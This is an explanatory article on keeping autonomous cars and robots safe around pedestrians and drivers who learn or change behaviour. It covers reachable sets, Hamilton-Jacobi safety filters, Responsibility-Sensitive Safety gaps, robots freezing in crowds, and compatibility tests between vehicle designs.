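| The margin changes after every error | A miss rate close to 10% | Tests on the errors or the radius |
| An agent waits for the right moment | Nothing unusual | Nothing in the records before the switch |
| The car never tries an action | No misses for that action | Random trials with known probabilities, where the risk is acceptable |
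| Many systems share a predictor | Normal coverage for each system | Counts of simultaneous misses across systems |
| Many systems have similar safety rules | Normal results until all of them react | Joint stress tests and shared data on how the systems would respond |

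## What can a system rely on when prediction is not enough?

No test can warn an operator about an agent that behaves normally until it benefits from behaving differently. To protect a car from such an agent, designers have to assume less about it, for example only how fast it can move or how hard it can brake. The agent's learning doesn't weaken this kind of guarantee, because a pedestrian who has worked out how the car behaves still can't run any faster. But the car has to leave much more room than it would if it could rely on predictions.

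### Everywhere a pedestrian could be

A *reachable set* contains every position an agent could occupy at a given time without exceeding its physical limits. A pedestrian with a top speed of 2 metres per second can be anywhere within 6 metres of their starting point after 3 seconds, an area of about 113 square metres. By comparison, a learned radius of 0.78 metres covers about 2 square metres.

The top speed is also an assumption. An overview by IEEE (2022), an engineering association that sets technical standards, lists measured pedestrian speeds. They range from an average of 1.5 metres per second at a crosswalk to a maximum of 12.4 for someone running across an intersection. At 12.4 metres per second, a pedestrian could be anywhere in an area of more than 4,300 square metres after 3 seconds.

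Engineers shrink the sets of positions that other road users could reach by assuming more about their behaviour. One method, which *Fully Automated Verification of Linear Time-Invariant Systems against Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2023) refines, computes all the space that other cars could occupy and then removes whatever the traffic rules forbid. *Experimental Validation of Safe MPC for Autonomous Driving in Uncertain Environments* (2023) assumes that pedestrians are rational and obey the road code. *Data-Driven Reachability Analysis of Pedestrians Using Behavior Modes* (2023) builds smaller sets from recorded walks, because the usual sets are so large that they can keep two automated cars waiting at a crossing for a single pedestrian. Each added assumption lets the car move more freely, but a learning agent may stop meeting it.

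### The other agent as an opponent

Staying out of the whole reachable set is more cautious than necessary, because the car can watch the pedestrian and react. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Bansal, Chen et al., 2017) describes a method that accounts for this by treating the encounter as a game in which the car tries to avoid a collision and the other agent tries to cause one. The other agent has a slight advantage, because it can respond instantly to the car's current action. Real pedestrians don't usually want a collision, but a car that can avoid one in this game is safe whatever a pedestrian does within the assumed limits.

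In the step-by-step form used by Feng, Sahin and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control*, the value of a situation x at step k is

Vₖ(x) = min(ℓ(x), max over u of min over d of Vₖ₊₁(f(x, u, d))).

ℓ(x) is the present distance from a collision, u is the car's action, d is the opponent's, and f gives the next situation. The calculation starts at the last step, where V equals ℓ, and works backwards. If V is zero or less, the opponent can force a collision. A *safety filter* lets the car follow any planner while V is well above zero, and switches to the action that maximises V when V approaches zero.

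Suppose a car 4.5 metres long can brake at 8 metres per second squared but can't swerve or speed up. A pedestrian who can move at 2 metres per second stands 2 metres from its lane, so could reach it in one second. At 10 metres per second, the car needs 6.25 metres to stop. If its front is at most 5.5 metres from the crossing point, the whole car can pass before the pedestrian gets there. Between 5.5 and 6.25 metres, the car can neither stop in time nor get past, so the pedestrian can force a collision.

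A gap like this exists at every speed, so the car must stop and wait even if the pedestrian never moves. If a pedestrian walking into the car's side counts as a collision, the car can pass only people who stand about 2.1 metres or more from the lane.

### What the game costs to compute

The standard method solves the game on a grid of situations, and the number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of variables. In *Online Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop*, Weekly and Bayen (2026) solved a three-variable pursuit game in 9 milliseconds on a workstation graphics card. A four-variable game took 16 milliseconds on a coarse grid and 0.22 seconds with 51 points per variable. If the time per point stayed the same, a fifth variable would raise this to about 11 seconds and a sixth to nearly 10 minutes. Each additional pedestrian adds at least two variables.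 For a pursuit game with 15 vehicles, *HJ-Gauss* (2026) puts the grid at about 10⁹⁰ cells.

Neural networks can approximate the solution for larger problems. Feng and colleagues tested their approximation on problems with up to 80 variables and used a learned safety filter to keep a physical model car from colliding. But an approximation can label a dangerous situation safe, so the proof no longer applies directly. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026) therefore adjusts the point at which the filter takes over according to its past prediction errors. This method has the same limits as adaptive conformal inference, including that it cannot control when the misses occur.

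### Rules that assume reasonable conduct

Another approach is to assume that other drivers behave reasonably and to state exactly what that means. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, proposed a set of rules for this called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). They point out that a car surrounded by others on a motorway cannot rule out a collision, so RSS aims to ensure that the car never causes one.

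For a car following another, RSS requires a gap of at least

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / (2b) − w² / (2B),

or zero if the result is negative. The rear car drives at speed v and the front car at w. The rear car's response time is ρ, during which it may accelerate by up to a, and it then brakes by at least b. The formula assumes that the front car never brakes harder than B.

If both cars drive at 20 metres per second, with ρ = 0.5 seconds, a = 2, b = 4 and B = 8 metres per second squared, the rear car may travel 10.25 metres before braking and 55.1 metres while braking. The front car travels at least 25 metres before it stops. The required gap is therefore about 40.4 metres.

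The safety proof works by induction. No rear-end collision can happen while the gap is sufficient. When the gap becomes too small, the rear car responds as the formula assumes until the gap is sufficient again or the car has stopped, and then the same argument applies again. The car can check each neighbour separately and obey the strictest resulting limit, which avoids the exponential computation needed to solve the game.

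The formula does not define reasonable braking. IEEE 2846, a standard published in April 2022, lists the assumptions that designers must consider in a set of driving scenarios. For a car behind another road user, for instance, they must consider a limit on how hard that road user can brake. Under the standard, behaviour is reasonably foreseeable if it is "technically possible and with a credible or measurable rate of occurrence".

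IEEE 2846 gives no numbers for the limits. *An Ontology-based Approach Towards Traceable Behavior Specifications in Automated Driving* (2024) notes that the standard covers only assumptions about motion and leaves further refinement to regulators or manufacturers. The 2022 overview mentions a German regulation that lets designers assume that vehicles ahead brake at no more than 10 metres per second squared. A companion document (IEEE, 2025) explains how to choose and validate values, and a 2025 amendment adds lane changes and more types of road user. According to the IEEE working group, the standard doesn't cover prediction errors or guarantee the safety of the whole system. Jack Weast, an Intel engineer who helped develop the standard, told Fierce Electronics that perfect safety would mean driving at 5 miles per hour or slower, or not at all.

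### When others stop meeting the assumption

If new software makes the vans ahead of the car brake at 10 metres per second squared in an emergency, a van stops in 20 metres instead of 25. A car that leaves 40.4 metres and does only what RSS requires then needs 5 metres more than it has, and it hits the van at about 6 metres per second. Braking harder than the required minimum could prevent the crash, but the proof no longer guarantees that. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that the proof fails if the front car brakes harder than assumed. They also explain that designers can't simply set B very high, because with an unlimited B the car would have to treat every vehicle ahead as if it were standing still. In this example, that would require a gap of 65.4 metres.

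A broken limit is easier to detect than a rising miss rate. If the assumed limit on acceleration is 8 metres per second squared, one reliable measurement of 10 disproves it, although the first such measurement may come from a crash. Testing a 10 percent miss rate may take thousands of encounters.

The proof still holds if other drivers learn within the limits, but what they learn can slow the car down. Drivers who notice the 40-metre gap can keep cutting into it, and the car has to fall back each time. If a driver cuts in so closely that it causes a crash, RSS assigns responsibility to that driver, but it can't always prevent the crash.

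Defining "foreseeable" by how often something occurs creates another problem, because the rate can change as road users learn. A manoeuvre that is very rare among human drivers may become common around cautious automated cars. The stated scope of the 2025 companion document includes updating assumptions as a scenario unfolds, but does not mention road users who learn over months.

### The robot that finds no safe path

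In a crowd, the sets of possible positions can cover every route. *Unfreezing the Robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) describes the *freezing robot problem*, in which a planner classifies every way forward as unsafe and the robot stops or makes unnecessary detours. For eight pedestrians, the 113-square-metre sets above have a combined area of about 900 square metres, equal to a square 30 metres across.

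Trautman and Krause found that better predictions of each person's path do not keep a robot from freezing in a crowd. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) explains that a robot can freeze even if it knows everyone's exact path. People walking towards the robot may leave no gap wide enough for it, although they would make room if it kept moving. A planner that treats their paths as fixed does not account for this.

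In *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, Trautman, Ma and colleagues tested a planner that models how people cooperate with a robot by making room for it, over 488 completed runs. At densities near one person per square metre, it performed about as well as people steering the robot by remote control. A planner that didn't model cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often, and a simpler reactive planner failed above 0.55 people per square metre. Too much caution can therefore make a robot less safe as well as slower. But the cooperative planner depends on people continuing to make room, so it needs a correct model of how they react.

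### Learning to go first

Soni and Fox (2026), in *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, cite earlier video observations to argue that pedestrians quickly learn to push in front of vehicles that always give way, which then make no progress. They propose keeping a small chance that the vehicle won't yield.

Even a small chance that a car won't yield could be enough to deter a pedestrian from going first. Suppose the pedestrian saves 5 seconds by going first if the car yields, and considers a collision as bad as losing C seconds. Going first is worthwhile only if the chance that the car won't yield is below 5/(5 + C). If C is a million seconds, a chance of 5 in a million is enough to deter the pedestrian. If C is 3 seconds, the chance has to be at least 62.5 percent. A car that always yields deters nobody, so using this threat means deliberately accepting a risk that the safety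 margin was meant to remove. Soni and Fox suggest that the discomfort of a vehicle coming too close might replace the threat of a collision.

They tested the idea with a real vehicle and 27 pedestrians, who each made 20 crossings. At each decision the vehicle chose between full and half speed, with probabilities calculated from a game in which each side gains by passing first but loses by colliding. Pedestrians won 57 percent of the contested situations. Their behaviour fitted the model best with C at about 3 seconds, probably because the vehicle moved at only 0.2 metres per second and a safety operator could stop it.

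The operator had to do so three times. The participants involved said they were deliberately testing the operator and would have been less aggressive without this safeguard. This is direct evidence, though from very few people, that pedestrians exploit a protection they know about. The experiment doesn't show how fast pedestrians learn to exploit a vehicle that always yields, because it included no such vehicle. The experimenters moved the vehicle's starting point after each crossing to keep the contests close, so the 57 percent doesn't indicate how often pedestrians would win in ordinary traffic.

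Other findings also suggest this, but they don't come from following the same people over time. *Wait or cross?* (2026) cites an Australian survey of 493 people, who were more willing to make risky crossings in front of automated cars than in front of human drivers. Drivers also left smaller median gaps when cutting in ahead of Waymo cars. People may have learned from experience that automated cars are careful, or they may have expected it from the start.

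### A learned margin with a worst-case fallback

Designers can use a learned margin for efficiency and rely on a worst-case calculation for safety. *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with a Safety Guarantee for Automated Driving* (2020) describes a car that plans two routes. The optimistic route covers only part of the uncertainty about other vehicles, and the fail-safe route avoids every position those vehicles could reach without breaking certain traffic rules. The car takes the next step of the optimistic route only if a fail-safe route will still exist afterwards. Otherwise it follows the fail-safe route it already has.

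If another driver's behaviour falls outside the learned margin, the car then typically brakes suddenly instead of colliding, as long as the others obey those rules. The fallback is ready before anything unusual happens, so the car doesn't have to detect a change in behaviour. But a driver can still learn to trigger the fallback to go first.

A fallback can also use what the car has inferred about the other agent. *Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference* (2026) uses conformal prediction to check a filter that does this, and treats rare inference failures separately from errors in the filter. In simulated encounters between a vehicle and a pedestrian, this method certified a filter that interfered with the planner less often than one certified by ordinary conformal prediction. The result depends on the inference usually being right, and a pedestrian who learns to mislead the car could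 make it wrong more often.

Weekly and Bayen propose recalculating the worst case while driving, so that it reflects the current road surface and limits on other vehicles. They have tested their solver in a simulation of six quadcopters fighting wildfires in changing wind. They say they still need to compare it with precomputed filters when conditions change during a mission.

### Limits on how the others may change

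Regulators or companies could also restrict the other agents. If a company promised to keep one software version for three months and to stop it learning between encounters, its vehicles would be reactive agents during that time, and others could calibrate against them. If the company announced an update in advance, other operators could return to wide margins on the day of the update instead of waiting for a test to detect the change. These are only proposals, and they can't bind pedestrians or human drivers.

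Shared plans and common protocols have a long record. Airliners' collision-avoidance systems, for example, coordinate so that one aircraft climbs while the other descends. Li, Fiaschi and colleagues (2026), in *Compatibility and future-proof testing for multi-agent systems*, note that such protocols guarantee safety only if every participant follows them. They consider central design unrealistic where companies keep their software secret, and propose that a regulator publish reference agents for companies to test their own agents against.

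Two companies' vehicles can each pass those tests and still be unsafe together. Suppose cars drive in a line at 20 metres per second with 20-metre gaps, and the reference car brakes at 8 metres per second squared after half a second. A car that brakes at 10 after half a second and a car that brakes at 5 after 0.2 seconds are each safe both ahead of and behind the reference car. But if the second car follows the first, it needs 44 metres to stop and has only 40, made up of the 20-metre gap and the 20 metres the first car travels while braking.

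Li and colleagues derive a stricter test that prevents this. In the simplest case, a new car must not brake harder than the hardest-braking reference car or need more distance to stop than the one that needs the most. Both cars in the example fail. Publishing more reference agents can let more designs pass, because it establishes which conventions everyone must follow.

In a simulated warehouse, Li and colleagues compared 256 robot designs that differed in when they gave way. Only 38 worked safely and without deadlock alongside copies of themselves, and the largest group of designs that worked together contained five. The theory treats each design as fixed, so a car that keeps learning after it passes the test may no longer behave as it did when it passed. A single update raises the same problem on a larger scale, since it can change two million vehicles overnight. Each new version would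 have to pass the test again before release. So far, researchers have applied the test only to simple simulated vehicles and robots.
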